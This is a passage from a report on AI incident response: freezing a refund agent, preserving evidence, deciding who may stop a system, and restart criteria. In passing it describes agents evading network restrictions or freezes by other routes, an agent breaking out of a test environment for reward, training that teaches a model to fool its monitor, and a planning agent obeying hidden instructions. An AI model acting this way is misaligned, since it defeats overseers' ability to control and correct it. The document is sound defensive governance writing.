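An AI failure can take weeks to explain, and the organisation needs to know what to do with the system in the meantime. Brennen recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before it goes into service. The plan describes how the system will run, if at all, while its operators investigate. For the refund agent, a single page listing the available freezes, the clerks who take over, and the figures to watch might be enough.

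Brennen also lists nine topics for an incident response policy, one of which is "surveillance vs. interdiction", the choice between letting the activity continue under observation and interrupting it. Investigators often have good reasons to watch. For example, if the retailer blocks the first fraudulent refund in a scheme, it may never learn which other accounts belong to the same group.

The risk of watching depends on how much the agent could pay out before someone intervenes. The refund agent handles about 200 sessions in half an hour and normally pays out about $5,000. With a limit of $2,000 on each refund, the worst case is about $400,000. A manager who expects the normal figure will be more willing to watch than one who plans for the worst case. The retailer can avoid most of this dilemma by letting the sessions continue while the payment software delays the money. Investigators can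 then see what the agent tries to do, though honest customers will get their refunds late.

This compromise doesn't work when the harm is immediate, as when an assistant reveals private data or gives dangerous medical advice. The organisation should then interrupt the system before investigating, because the people receiving the advice haven't agreed to take part in an investigation.

Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* calls for at least one containment action that staff can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to learn the root cause. During that first hour, they might block inputs known to cause harm, switch on content filters or restrict access. Over the first 24 hours they extend these measures to variants of the problem, and over the following days or weeks they repair its source. They monitor the system for a period after each stage,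 because a system that gives varying outputs may pass one test and fail the next.

This standard is useful because a company can test it with a stopwatch. But the clock starts only when someone declares an incident, so a team that argues for three hours about whether to declare one can still meet the limit. A single action is also enough, even a filter for one kind of request, so a company could pass without any way of stopping its system. For the refund agent, 60 minutes is too long, since more than 400 sessions would run in that time. Ten minutes is a better limit for freezing the whole agent, and payments should stop automatically within one minute.

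According to the National Law Review, the October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA say operators should build ways to rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity. When an incident occurs, operators should automatically shut down the affected trajectories and pause similar agents. They should then revoke any credentials the agents accessed, rebuild compromised environments, and remove hidden channels or code that would let the activity resume.

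Pausing similar agents makes sense because copies of one model are likely to share its flaws. If a coding agent has found a way around a network restriction, another copy working on the same task may find it an hour later. A pause is less disruptive than a shutdown because the operator can resume the work if an investigation clears the other copies.

The shutdown policies that The Vanguard USA describes also cover failed controls and monitors. An operator that stops only for observed misconduct has no reason to act when its monitor fails, even though misconduct would be hardest to see then.

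Most monitor outages will have ordinary causes, though. A monitor that works 99.9% of the time is still down for nearly nine hours a year, and the retailer would struggle to justify closing its whole refund service each time instead of just suspending payments. A laboratory testing an agent with strong hacking skills loses less by stopping everything, and faces much more danger if the agent runs unmonitored for an hour.

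### Stopping quickly without losing the evidence

The fastest way to stop an AI agent is often to kill its process or delete its virtual machine. This can erase the contents of memory, including the instructions the agent received and the steps it was about to take. Copying the memory first takes time, during which the agent may go on doing harm.

Responders need more than ordinary server logs. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* lists six kinds of evidence:

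1. The prompt and its context
2. The tools and capabilities available to the agent
3. The actions it took, with a trace of its decisions
4. The authority it had, and who delegated it
5. Its outputs, and where they went next
6. A snapshot of its configuration

SC Media recommends collecting these before further changes to the system obscure what happened. The October practices, which concern developers, add model weights, intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of a model at earlier points in training), the environment the agent ran in, and the actions its controls rejected. Rejected actions are easy to overlook because they did no harm, but a record of 30 failed attempts to pay a stranger's card would help an investigator understand the one that succeeded.

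The retailer can't copy the supplier's model, so it should have a contractual right to ask the supplier to keep the relevant version and logs. It can collect the rest itself. The following order stops the harm early and leaves most of the evidence intact:

1. Block the harmful action at the system that receives it. The payment software refuses the agent's requests while the agent's own software keeps running.
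2. Stop new sessions and suspend the open ones without deleting them.
3. Copy what would disappear in a shutdown, such as the contents of memory, pending tool calls and the current configuration.
4. Suspend the automatic deletion of logs, and put copies where the agent and its usual administrators can't change them.
5. Revoke the agent's remaining credentials and shut down whatever still poses a risk.
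6. Only then roll back, patch or rebuild anything.

Step 2 should closely follow step 1, because an agent that meets an obstacle may try another route. If the payment software starts refusing refunds, for example, the agent might offer customers store credit instead. Step 4 also needs what Brennen calls chain of custody instructions. Somebody records who copied each item, when, and who has had access to it since, so that a court or regulator can rely on the item later.

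Article 73 of the EU's AI Act limits changes to a system before the authorities know of an incident, which gives some providers another reason to leave repairs until last.

This order is unsafe if the retailer can't block the harmful action from outside. An agent that controls machinery near people, or can reach systems its operator doesn't know about, may do more damage in the minutes that copying takes. In that case the operator should cut the power or kill the process and accept the loss of evidence. It can reduce the loss by continuously sending logs to a separate system, so a sudden stop erases only the last few seconds.

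Preserving the state also protects customers. If the freeze interrupts a refund, the bank may have received the payment while the retailer's records still show the request as open, and a clerk could pay it again. The retailer therefore needs a list of the sessions that were open when the freeze began, and a clerk should check each one against the payment software before doing anything else.

### Knight Capital and the hasty rollback

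In 2012 a quick repair made an incident worse at the US brokerage Knight Capital, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described in its October 2013 order against the firm. The software was conventional, not AI, but the engineers faced the same pressure to act before they understood the cause.

Knight was preparing its order router, the system that sends customers' orders to stock exchanges, for a new trading programme. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function Knight no longer used but had never deleted. When trading opened on 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and activated the old function. The function sent out orders continuously because it could no longer detect when it had filled a customer's request.

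Knight's staff looked for the cause while the router was still trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. The incoming orders still carried the setting, so the old function started on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, while processing 212 customer orders, the router made more than four million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million.

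It was reasonable to suspect the most recent change, and in many incidents that would have been correct, but testing the theory on a live system was a mistake. A freeze at the connection to the exchanges would have stopped the orders whatever their cause. It would also have preserved the best clue, the difference between one server and the other seven, which the rollback removed.

The SEC found that Knight had no supervisory procedures to guide its staff in such an incident. A freeze would have left some customers' orders unfilled, and Knight would still have owned shares it didn't want, but this harm would have been small compared with that of another half hour of uncontrolled trading.

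### The harm a freeze can do

Knight stopped too late. Stopping too much is also a risk, which the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) emphasises. The AI Incident Response System (AI-IRS) is a conceptual framework that adds two criteria, observability and controllability, to conventional incident response. Observability is how well an operator can see what an AI system is doing and why. Controllability is how far the operator can limit the effects of the AI system's behaviour.

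An operator with good controls but poor visibility tends to stop more than it needs to. The institute's example is an assistant that answers questions from a collection of documents, one of which contains private data. If the operator can't find and isolate that document, it may have to shut down the whole assistant. An operator with the opposite problem can see the fault but has no way to intervene.

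The institute therefore recommends containment at the "smallest possible unit". An operator might switch to another model, disconnect one external service or stop one module, and leave everything else running. The institute also recommends a separate control interface with higher privileges that stays usable when the AI system is behaving abnormally.

In one of its hypothetical scenarios, a planning agent reads a report with hidden instructions and ships goods from a warehouse at night. In the version without good records, the developer, the provider and the user can't agree on the cause, and the user returns to manual work. In the other version, an automatic policy system blocks the shipment and lets the remaining tasks continue. The scenario illustrates the idea well but isn't evidence that it works. It assumes that the response system recognises the hidden instructions at once, which is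 the main difficulty.

The objection is stronger when other services depend on the system. If a hospital stops a tool that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations, doctors may have to prescribe without the check, and some patients could be worse off than with a slightly faulty tool. Saul suggests a decision tree that starts by asking what the organisation can isolate without breaking its operations and what the consequences of doing nothing would be. The second question helps because a manager who considers only the first will usually find a reason to leave the system on.

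The Israeli security company Check Point similarly regards shutdown switches as a last resort because they stop useful work along with the dangerous action, according to ETN's Finnish trade article *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*. The company warns that users will find ways around controls that interrupt them too readily. It prefers to assess each action an agent plans, block the dangerous ones and offer the agent a safe alternative. In the company's own experiments, offering an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and the agents finished nearly as many tasks as they did without any security controls.

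Check Point tested this in a research setting, not in a commercial product, and it has an interest in selling an alternative to the switch. It still wants an immediate, automatic stop when an attacker has taken over an agent. It therefore disagrees with advocates of freezes mostly about over-eager agents, which it considers far more common than hijacked ones. Steering is a reasonable first step for over-eager agents, provided a freeze remains available if steering fails.

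A good fallback resolves much of the objection. Besides backup systems, the NIST Playbook suggests considering partly automated or manual methods. If the retailer freezes the whole agent, about 417 requests an hour go to clerks. If each request takes five minutes, a clerk can handle 12 an hour, so the retailer needs 35 clerks at work to keep up. With only ten, the queue grows by almost 300 an hour and reaches about 2,400 by the end of an eight-hour shift.

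These figures change considerably if the retailer freezes only payments, because the agent can still collect the details and prepare each case. Suppose the agent proposes a refund in 80% of cases and a clerk can approve or reject each proposal in a minute. That makes 333 decisions an hour, which six clerks can handle.

The clerks, however, are now relying on an agent that may be faulty. A clerk who reads only the agent's summary will approve a false claim if the summary is convincing. The clerk should compare the original order with the refund policy, and if this takes three minutes instead of one, the retailer needs 17 clerks. Switching to another model is also risky, because a backup from the same supplier may have the same fault, and one that nobody has tested on refund cases could introduce new ones.

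Fallbacks and narrow scopes therefore weaken the case against freezes but do not remove it. Both have to be in place before the incident, and a narrow scope is safe only if responders have some evidence of where the fault lies. If they have no such evidence and the possible harm is serious, temporarily stopping the whole system is justified, even though it will sometimes prove excessive. Responders can then restart the parts they clear.

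### A ladder of freezes for the refund agent

The retailer can arrange its freezes in escalating steps, using the thresholds it has already set. The first column shows which part of the service stops.

| Freeze | Trigger | What continues | Fallback | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session | The detector flags the session | All other sessions | A clerk finishes the case | Before payment, automatically |
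| Refusals in one region | The region's refusal rate stays outside its normal range for a week | Approvals there, and all service elsewhere | A clerk reviews each proposed refusal | One hour |
| All payments | Payments pass $30,000 in an hour, the payment monitor is silent for five minutes, or the agent tries to pay a different card | Questions, order checks and case preparation | Clerks approve refunds | One minute, automatically |
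| One model version | The morning test shows about 30 changed decisions in 200 old cases | The previous version, if the supplier offers it and it passes the same test | The previous version, or clerks | One hour |
| The whole agent | At least 15 alarms in an hour, use of the canary password, or evidence that someone has tampered with logs or monitors | The ordinary refund form and telephone line | Clerks take urgent cases first | Ten minutes |

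The regional freeze is narrow, and most customers in the region notice no difference. One clerk can review the roughly 60 proposed refusals a day in five hours, at five minutes each.

Freezing a model version means rolling back to the previous one, which requires some care after Knight's experience. The retailer should suspend payments, save the results of the failed test, and run the older version on the same 200 cases before using it. If the supplier has withdrawn that version, the retailer has to freeze the whole agent. The retailer has no training process to stop, but it should tell the supplier about the failure, because its other customers may have the same problem.

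If someone uses the canary password, responders skip the narrower freezes and freeze the whole agent, because nobody knows what else the agent or intruder has reached. In less alarming cases, they can start with a narrow freeze and widen it if the signal hasn't returned to normal within ten minutes. The plan should also state that time limit, because a team that has just frozen payments will want to wait a little longer.

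## Who may order a freeze

The retailer's ladder of freezes sets out what stops and how fast, but each step also needs a person or a piece of software with the authority to start it. Under MANAGE 2.4, responsibilities for taking a system out of operation "are assigned and understood". A policy that names the chief technology officer would satisfy that wording, but it would help very little if the refund agent started overpaying at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. An executive who works 40 hours a week is on duty for 24% of the week, so an incident at a random hour will probably happen when she is off duty.

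When a system may have to be stopped within minutes, a responsibility is assigned only if someone holds it at every hour of the week and a deputy takes over when that person doesn't answer. It is understood if the holder knows, without looking it up, what she may stop and how to stop it. Her colleagues also need to know what she may stop, because an engineer who runs the payment software may refuse an order from a stranger. The retailer can test all of this by calling the on-call engineer at an awkward hour and asking.

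In GOVERN 2, NIST asks for teams and individuals who are "empowered, responsible, and trained", and in the Playbook it suggests that organisations document the "delegation of authorities". It doesn't name the power to stop a system as one of those authorities. *AI incident response plans*, from the IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists, addresses that power more directly. It lists six questions that employees should be able to answer if an incident happened today, including who can make the "no-go" decision to pause or stop operations.

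IAPP also recommends putting one person or body in charge of the plan, such as a chief risk officer or an AI ethics board. That makes sense for keeping the plan up to date, but a board that meets once a month can't stop a payment in time, so the plan's owner usually won't be the one who may order a freeze.

### Four powers

"Authority over the system" is too coarse a grant, because it covers four powers that call for different people.

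| Power | What it permits | Who might hold it for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alarm | Making somebody check; nothing stops | Any employee, customer or supplier, and every monitor |
| Freeze | Stopping a session, a tool or the whole agent | Any clerk for a session; shift managers for payments; the engineer on call and two deputies for the whole agent |
| Widen or narrow | Changing what an existing freeze covers | The engineer on call may widen; only the incident commander may narrow |
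| Release | Ending the freeze | The executive who answers for the agent, with the agreement of someone outside the team that runs it |

The incident commander directs the response. Narrowing a freeze restarts part of the system. If the commander reopens payments under $50 while larger ones stay frozen, she needs evidence that the small payments are safe. Widening a freeze is a new freeze and should be just as easy to order as the original one.

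The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, includes a sample table of responsibilities for taking a model offline. The incident commander is accountable for the decision, and an AI engineer carries it out. They consult the legal department and inform the communications team. This would work well during office hours, but at night a lawyer who doesn't pick up the phone can hold up the freeze, because "consult" normally means asking before acting. The commander may also have no role until someone has declared an incident.

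The coalition tells readers to adapt the table, and the retailer could make two changes. Its lawyers would advise while the plan is being drafted and be told about each freeze afterwards, and the engineer on call could freeze the agent before anyone had declared an incident.

### Why many may stop and few may restart

These assignments are lopsided on purpose. The argument for making it easier to stop a system than to restart it has five premises:

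1. While a faulty system runs, the harm grows, and some of it is irreversible.
2. An unnecessary freeze has a limited cost, most of which the organisation can make good.
3. The person who first sees the fault is often junior, and may be the only one who has seen it.
4. Each additional approval makes a freeze slower and more likely to fail.
5. A restart is rarely so urgent that it can't wait for a second opinion, and a mistaken restart brings the harm back.

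It follows that one person's judgement should be enough to stop the system, while restarting it should take more.

To quantify the fourth premise, suppose three managers can each be reached within ten minutes on 80% of nights, independently of one another. A freeze can be ordered in time on only 51% of nights if all three must agree, compared with 99% if any one of them may order it.

The October 2026 practices also require more authority to resume a run than to stop it. A programmed rule can shut down an affected run, but senior leadership must approve restarting it, according to The Vanguard USA.

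The second premise is the weakest. It holds for the retailer, where a freeze means customers get their money a day late, but it may fail for the hospital with the prescription checker, where a freeze could injure someone within the hour. Such an organisation can still let many people raise an alarm or freeze a single function, but the person who orders a whole-system freeze should know what the wards will do without the system.

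### False alarms, sabotage and pressure

If many people may stop a system, somebody will eventually stop it for no good reason. If each of 50 clerks could freeze the whole refund agent and did so by mistake once every five years, the retailer would have ten needless freezes a year, costing $400,000 at $40,000 each. With five equally careful people authorised instead, it would have one a year. Fewer people should therefore be allowed to order wider freezes. All 50 clerks can safely be allowed to freeze a session, since a mistake there costs $5.

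Sabotage is a separate concern because a saboteur can choose when to order a freeze. An employee with a grievance, or an attacker with a stolen password, could stop refunds on the busiest day of the year. The retailer can make this harder by tying each freeze to a named login and immediately notifying a second authorised person. It shouldn't require that person's consent beforehand, since this would bring back the delay. Saboteurs may also want to lift a freeze, as when a fraudster's scheme depends on a faulty agent. Requiring two people to approve a release protects against this.

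Commercial pressure does more damage than either, I think it is fair to assume, because it works silently.

An engineer who has formal authority to order a freeze may still leave the agent running on a holiday weekend because she expects to be blamed for lost sales, and nobody records her decision not to order one.

Her fear is reasonable, because most freezes at the 8% threshold will turn out to be unnecessary. A manager who reprimands staff for every unnecessary freeze is punishing them for following the plan.

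A plan can address this with a written promise that nobody will be penalized for ordering a freeze in good faith. It should define good faith, for example as recording a trigger or a specific concern, believing it, and telling the incident commander at once. The promise doesn't cover someone who invents a trigger. The retailer should also review every freeze afterwards and judge it by what the person knew at the time. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends "blameless" reviews, which look for causes without punishing anyone. The reviews should also cover late and missing freezes, or staff will learn that they are questioned only when they order one.

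Statutory protection is narrower than this. California's SB 53 shields certain employees of frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger, and Somani and colleagues recommend that governments set up disclosure channels and whistleblower safeguards for developers' staff. Both concern people who report concerns, so an engineer who stops a system without permission would have to rely on her employer's own rules.

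### What an hour's wait costs

Responders who already have the authority to order a freeze don't lose time finding and persuading someone else to order it. The refund agent handles about seven sessions a minute. If a fault affects one session in ten and each faulty session costs $2,000, every minute of waiting costs about $1,400.

| Wait for approval | Sessions | Faulty sessions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
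| 1 minute | 7 | 0.7 | $1,400 |
| 10 minutes | 69 | 7 | $14,000 |
| 1 hour | 417 | 42 | $83,000 |
| 8 hours | 3,333 | 333 | $667,000 |

After 29 minutes, the delay has cost as much as an unnecessary freeze of the whole agent.

These are losses from a severe fault, in which the agent pays $2,000 per refund, the most it is allowed. An ordinary refund is about $24, so if the fault only duplicated ordinary refunds, waiting an hour would cost about $1,000. The engineer seldom knows at the start which kind of fault she has.

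Approval has some value because the executive might recognise a false alarm. When 15 alarms in an hour make a real fault 80% likely, waiting an hour for her decision costs $67,000 on average. Even if she recognised every false alarm, the wait would save only $8,000 on average, because it has a 20% chance of avoiding a needless $40,000 freeze. Under that assumption, the wait saves more than it costs only if the probability of a real fault is below about 32%.

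If the alarm has an even chance of being real, a ten-minute check compares better, because it costs about $7,000 and could save up to $20,000. The retailer can get most of that benefit without that expense by freezing payments immediately and using the ten minutes to decide whether to widen the freeze.

### Freezes without a human order

Even an engineer with full authority has to wake up, log in and read the alarm. If that takes ten minutes and an automatic freeze takes one, automation saves $12,500 in a severe incident. A needless payment freeze might cost $500 in clerks' time, so automation would pay for itself with up to 25 false freezes for each real one.

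An automatic freeze makes sense when harm spreads faster than people can respond, the trigger is a fact that needs no interpretation, the freeze is narrow or causes little disruption, and the fallback can start immediately. A payment to the wrong card meets all four conditions. A rise in refusals in one region fails the first two, because it develops over days and somebody has to interpret it.

US stock exchanges halt trading automatically, so nobody has to decide whether a fall in prices is a panic. Trading in shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, except near the end of the day. This halt ends on a timer, whereas an emergency freeze lasts until someone has met its release condition.

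If neither a person nor a programmed rule is satisfactory alone, the plan can combine them. The monitor alerts the engineer on call, and payments stop after five minutes unless she vetoes the freeze. This limits the loss from an unanswered alert to about $7,000. For a tool that patients need, a hospital might instead keep it running and alert a second and third person if the first doesn't answer.

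Monitoring software that is allowed to freeze an agent shouldn't also be able to release it, because an attacker who fooled the software could then restart the agent. The agent itself should have no access to the thresholds that trigger a freeze. GOVERN 3.2, which covers defining separate roles for people and AI systems in oversight, is the natural place to record both rules.

### Divided control

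The retailer doesn't control the whole system it would like to stop, and neither does anyone else.

| Party | Can stop | Can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Its agent's sessions, tools and credentials | The model for other customers |
| Model supplier | One customer's access, or a model version for everyone | Payments already queued in the retailer's software |
| Payment provider | Transactions under the agent's credential | The agent's conversations and other tools |
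| Cloud provider | The machines it rents out | Copies running elsewhere |

If the retailer discovers that the model follows instructions hidden in emails, it can cut its own connection within a minute. But a thousand other shops may still be running the same model, and the retailer can help them only by telling the supplier and perhaps the public.

By contrast, a supplier's freeze may stop more than necessary. Some suppliers can stop a single function. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's decision in February 2024 to pause Gemini's generation of images of people. But if the fault lies in the model as a whole, the supplier may have to withdraw a version that hospitals use to sort X-rays and banks use to screen payments. It probably doesn't know which customers have a fallback.

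No contract can remove this conflict, but the parties can agree on the order of steps. If a fault threatens outsiders with serious harm, the supplier should be free to freeze the system first and explain afterwards. For a lesser fault, it could give an hour's notice, offer the previous version, or let a hospital keep a restricted service under a doctor's supervision.

Customers have to prepare for a supplier freezing a model they rely on. MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing* describes advice that operators of critical infrastructure plan to keep a minimum of essential operations going without internet, cloud or third-party services. CISA's officials also urge them to identify the partners they depend on and those that depend on them, and to test the arrangements on the whole system. The advice concerns cyberattacks and geopolitical crises, but a bank that loses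 its model to a supplier's freeze is in much the same position as one that loses it to an attack.

### The contract behind GOVERN 6.2

The retailer can write one part of its GOVERN 6.2 contingency process alone, the part about its own fallback. The rest depends on promises from the supplier, who may control the technical records and the means of repair. Besides notification clauses, participants in NIST's workshop wanted audit rights and commitments on evidence, according to ExecutiveGov. For a freeze, the contract should settle at least these points:

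- How quickly the supplier tells the retailer about a serious fault or a freeze, and through which channel.
- Which of the retailer's staff may ask the supplier to suspend its access at night, and how the supplier verifies the caller.
- When the supplier may freeze without notice, and whether an earlier version stays available.
- Which records the supplier preserves, and who may inspect them.
- Who bears the cost of a freeze that proves unnecessary.

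The last point affects whether anyone will use the others. A supplier that owes compensation for every hour of downtime has a reason to hesitate, as does the engineer who fears a reprimand. But a supplier that never pays for a needless freeze has less reason to build narrow ones. A reasonable compromise would excuse the supplier from paying for a good-faith freeze unless it ignored the agreed notice or had no way to isolate the faulty function. National Law Review advises companies to review their notice, cooperation, confidentiality and indemnity clauses with model developers.

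If the retailer buys the model through a cloud marketplace, its contract may be with a reseller that can neither freeze the model nor explain the fault. The retailer should insist that the reseller obtain the same promises from the developer.

### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. A retailer that runs such an open-weight model on its own servers has more control over its copy, because no supplier can change or withdraw it. But nobody can freeze all the copies. The developer can remove the download page and publish a warning, but people who already have the files can keep running the model.

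That leaves the organisations that run or host the copies. Zhang and colleagues describe a related case from early 2026, when OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. China's national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misread an instruction and delete emails or production data. Central regulators restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, and an industry alliance told organisations to monitor the agent and shut it down if it behaved abnormally.

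The regulators acted on the users, probably the only practical route, since anyone can keep a copy of open-source software. This works on organisations that answer to the government, but not on a criminal with a private server, whom only a hosting company or the police could stop.

### What governments can order

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that the people who oversee it can bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires the deployer to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A deployer that has reason to think normal use endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must also suspend the system.

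These articles leave the decision to stop a system with the company. They also depend on the delayed high-risk rules, so they start to apply in December 2027 at the earliest. An agent that only handles refunds probably isn't high-risk. Article 79 lets national market surveillance authorities order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that presents a risk.

For general-purpose models, Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls this a request, but a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The procedure has no emergency deadline, so it suits disputes that last weeks. It also concerns models on the EU market, so the Commission probably could not use it to stop a training run in California.

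The United States has no general equivalent. Zhang and colleagues note that it lacks comprehensive federal AI regulation, and that California and New York rely on published safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties of up to $1 million and $3 million respectively. Neither state's law establishes an office that can switch off a model.

Sector regulators can act within their fields. The Food and Drug Administration can order a recall of a dangerous medical device, including software that qualifies as one. In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of the robotaxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. A president might try to apply emergency statutes written for wars or economic crises, but it is uncertain whether these would cover a running AI model. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025)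 lists as an open question what a suitable emergency response plan for the US government would be.

### Proposals for an emergency power

The 2026 version of a paper by Zhang and colleagues, which circulated in 2025 as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, would have companies stop dangerous AI systems in an emergency and proposes no government shutdown switch. Developers would commit in advance to safety measures for each level of dangerous capability, and China's regulators could make approval of a new model before release conditional on those commitments. In an emergency, developers would suspend access to a critically dangerous model both inside and outside the company, and computing providers could cut off the hardware that a runaway system needs.

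*Taking control* (2023) goes much further, proposing an international consortium with systems for detecting emergencies, alarms that reach officials quickly, and a "kill switch" that regulators could use to halt AI development and deployment. Regulators would hold regular drills to measure how long it takes to stop a training run or withdraw a model from use.

The case for a public power to order a freeze is strongest when a company can stop but refuses. Voluntary promises offer weak protection against that. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the 20 companies that signed the 2024 Seoul commitments had failed to publish the safety frameworks they promised. They also report that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. A company that stops alone bears all the losses while a competitor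 may continue, but a public order can bind both.

Critics have several good objections to letting governments order a freeze. Officials know less than the developer about the fault and who depends on the model, so they may shut down too much or act too late. A government could use the power against a company it dislikes. A technical switch that reached every large data centre would be a very attractive target for attackers, and it still wouldn't reach open-weight copies or laboratories in countries outside the scheme.

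Most of these objections apply more strongly to a switch that officials control than to a legal power to order a company to use its own switch. Under such an order, the developer's engineers would carry out the freeze with mechanisms they had already tested, a court could review the order within days, and the law could limit orders to cases of imminent and severe harm. An order would be slower than a switch that officials control, and useless against a company that had lost control of its system. The drills in *Taking control* would be worth adopting in either case, because regulators and developers need to have timed how long it takes to halt a training run before they can set a realistic deadline for doing so.

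## Recovery and the conditions for lifting a freeze

Someone has to decide when a freeze can end. Organisations probably leave this out of their plans more often than any other part of a freeze, though there seems to be no survey on the question. A retailer can write a trigger such as "15 alarms in an hour" into its plan a year in advance, but it can't describe the repair for a fault it hasn't met yet. People also tend to think the emergency is over once the payments stop. And a vague condition such as "when it is safe" suits anyone who wants the agent back soon, because they can easily interpret it to allow an early restart.

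The framework does little to correct this, because NIST leaves the criteria for redeployment to each organisation. It does suggest that they take account of "trustworthy characteristics". Under MANAGE 4.1, the checks on a system in use cover validity and reliability, bias and fairness, privacy, and security and resilience. The release test therefore has to cover more than the original fault. For example, a repair that stopped double payments by making the refund agent refuse more customers would pass a payments test but fail a fairness test.

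Before anyone knows what the fault will be, a plan can specify what evidence is enough to lift a freeze, who judges that evidence, in what order functions return, and when the organisation should give up and retire the system. Lifting a freeze needs more people than imposing it, for the reasons in the previous section. The engineer who made the repair shouldn't judge it, and the judges should write down the pass mark before they see any results.

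### Restoring service and restoring trust

In SP 800-61r3, Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to check backups for signs of compromise before using them, restore essential services in the appropriate order, and confirm that systems work normally. They also recommend telling everyone involved in the recovery which authorisations each step needs, and declaring the recovery over only when it meets stated criteria.

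Working normally again is most of what matters for a server that ransomware has encrypted. The refund agent paid the wrong people, but it may have worked normally throughout its incident, in the sense that it logged in, answered promptly and paid by the approved route.

It helps to distinguish restoring service from restoring trust in the agent. Customers might be able to get refunds again by Tuesday noon, whether from clerks, an older model or the agent itself, but it might take another two weeks for the retailer to have enough evidence to let the agent pay without a clerk checking. A manager who treats the return of service as the end of the incident will cut the clerks' overtime while the retailer still needs them to check the agent's work.

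### What has to work before a restart

The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA contain the most specific federal advice on restarting. According to the National Law Review, operators should rebuild from verified copies of the model's weights, the software around it and its tool settings, and patch or report any vulnerability that the agent exploited. They should then confirm that the controls work, including monitors, logging, the list of network addresses the agent may contact, shutdown mechanisms, and restrictions on permissions.

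None of these checks concerns the agent's behaviour, but if the controls work, a failed repair will do limited damage. The retailer can test its own controls in an afternoon. Engineers feed the monitors a few known faults, try to reach a forbidden address from the agent's server, and time a freeze to see whether payments stop within a minute and the whole agent within ten minutes. The retailer can't verify the supplier's weights, so it has to ask which version it is getting and run its 200 old cases.

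Operators should also show that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille*, a French account of the practices, describes this as replaying the agent's actions to see whether the new protections would have blocked or spotted them. Rerunning the agent itself would teach engineers little, because it may respond differently to the same email. If they instead send the recorded payment request to a test copy of the payment software, they can see whether it rejects the request. They should also try another card and another amount, because it is easy to build a control that stops only one particular transaction.

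For an incident during training, the practices add "training-safe recovery", which means that the repair should neither reinforce the behaviour that led to the incident nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect. Suppose a coding agent earned a high score by breaking out of its test environment. If the laboratory resumes training from a checkpoint saved after that reward, the model keeps whatever it learned. If the laboratory instead penalises every transcript that its monitor flags, the model may learn to produce transcripts that the monitor doesn't flag. Resuming from an earlier checkpoint avoids the first problem, and keeping some monitors out of training reduces the second.

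Finally, the organisation documents its decision to restart and the residual risk it accepts. The retailer could do this in half a page, giving the cause (or noting that it is unknown), the test results and the limits still in force, with two signatures.

### Why the cause is hard to find

Nelson and colleagues recommend fixing the root causes of an incident before a system goes back into production. This is usually feasible in ordinary software because, as Microsoft describes it, a defect corresponds to a line of code. In an AI system, the problem may come from an interaction among training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents and the user's prompt, so an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without finding a single defect.

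Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, a presentation at NIST's May workshop, groups the difficulties of investigating AI failures under where, when and why. Failures depend closely on the setting, the data and the model's components. They can enter at many points, such as a data update, retraining, or even the response to an earlier incident. It is also hard to infer the cause of a system's behaviour from the behaviour alone. The second difficulty is a reason to avoid hasty repairs, since each repair is another change that investigators will later have to rule out.

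Suppose the supplier updated its model on the same Monday that the retailer reworded its refund policy, and the agent began to overpay. If the fault needs both changes, undoing either one will end it, and each company can truthfully report that the overpayments stopped when the other's change was reversed. To detect this interaction, engineers have to run the same cases through all four combinations of old or new model and old or new policy, which is possible only if the supplier still offers the old model. NIST notes in the Playbook that missing documentation for pre-trained models hinders root-cause analysis, and a deployer without access to the supplier's records may be unable to identify what in the update contributed to the fault.

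MeriTalk quotes NIST's workshop report as warning that response cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. This happens, for example, between finding the cause of an incident and fixing it.

### When nobody finds the cause

If the investigation ends without finding the cause, the retailer can't conclude that the fault is gone just because the overpayments have stopped. They may have stopped at four o'clock because a sale ended then, in which case they will return with the next sale.

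An organization that hasn't found the root cause can still show that its controls would now block the harm whatever produced it, estimate how often the refund agent still fails, and lower the amount the agent may pay so that another failure would cost less. Together these steps may justify restarting the agent. They don't satisfy the advice to fix root causes first, and the organization should say so when it records the decision.

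The argument gets weaker as the possible harm grows. If a hospital cannot explain why its dosing tool recommended a lethal dose, it would want to rule out even failures too rare for any reasonable number of tests to detect. The unexplained cause is then a good reason to keep the tool frozen or to limit it to suggestions that a pharmacist checks.

### How many clean sessions are enough

When n independent trials show no failure, there is a simple upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

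(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

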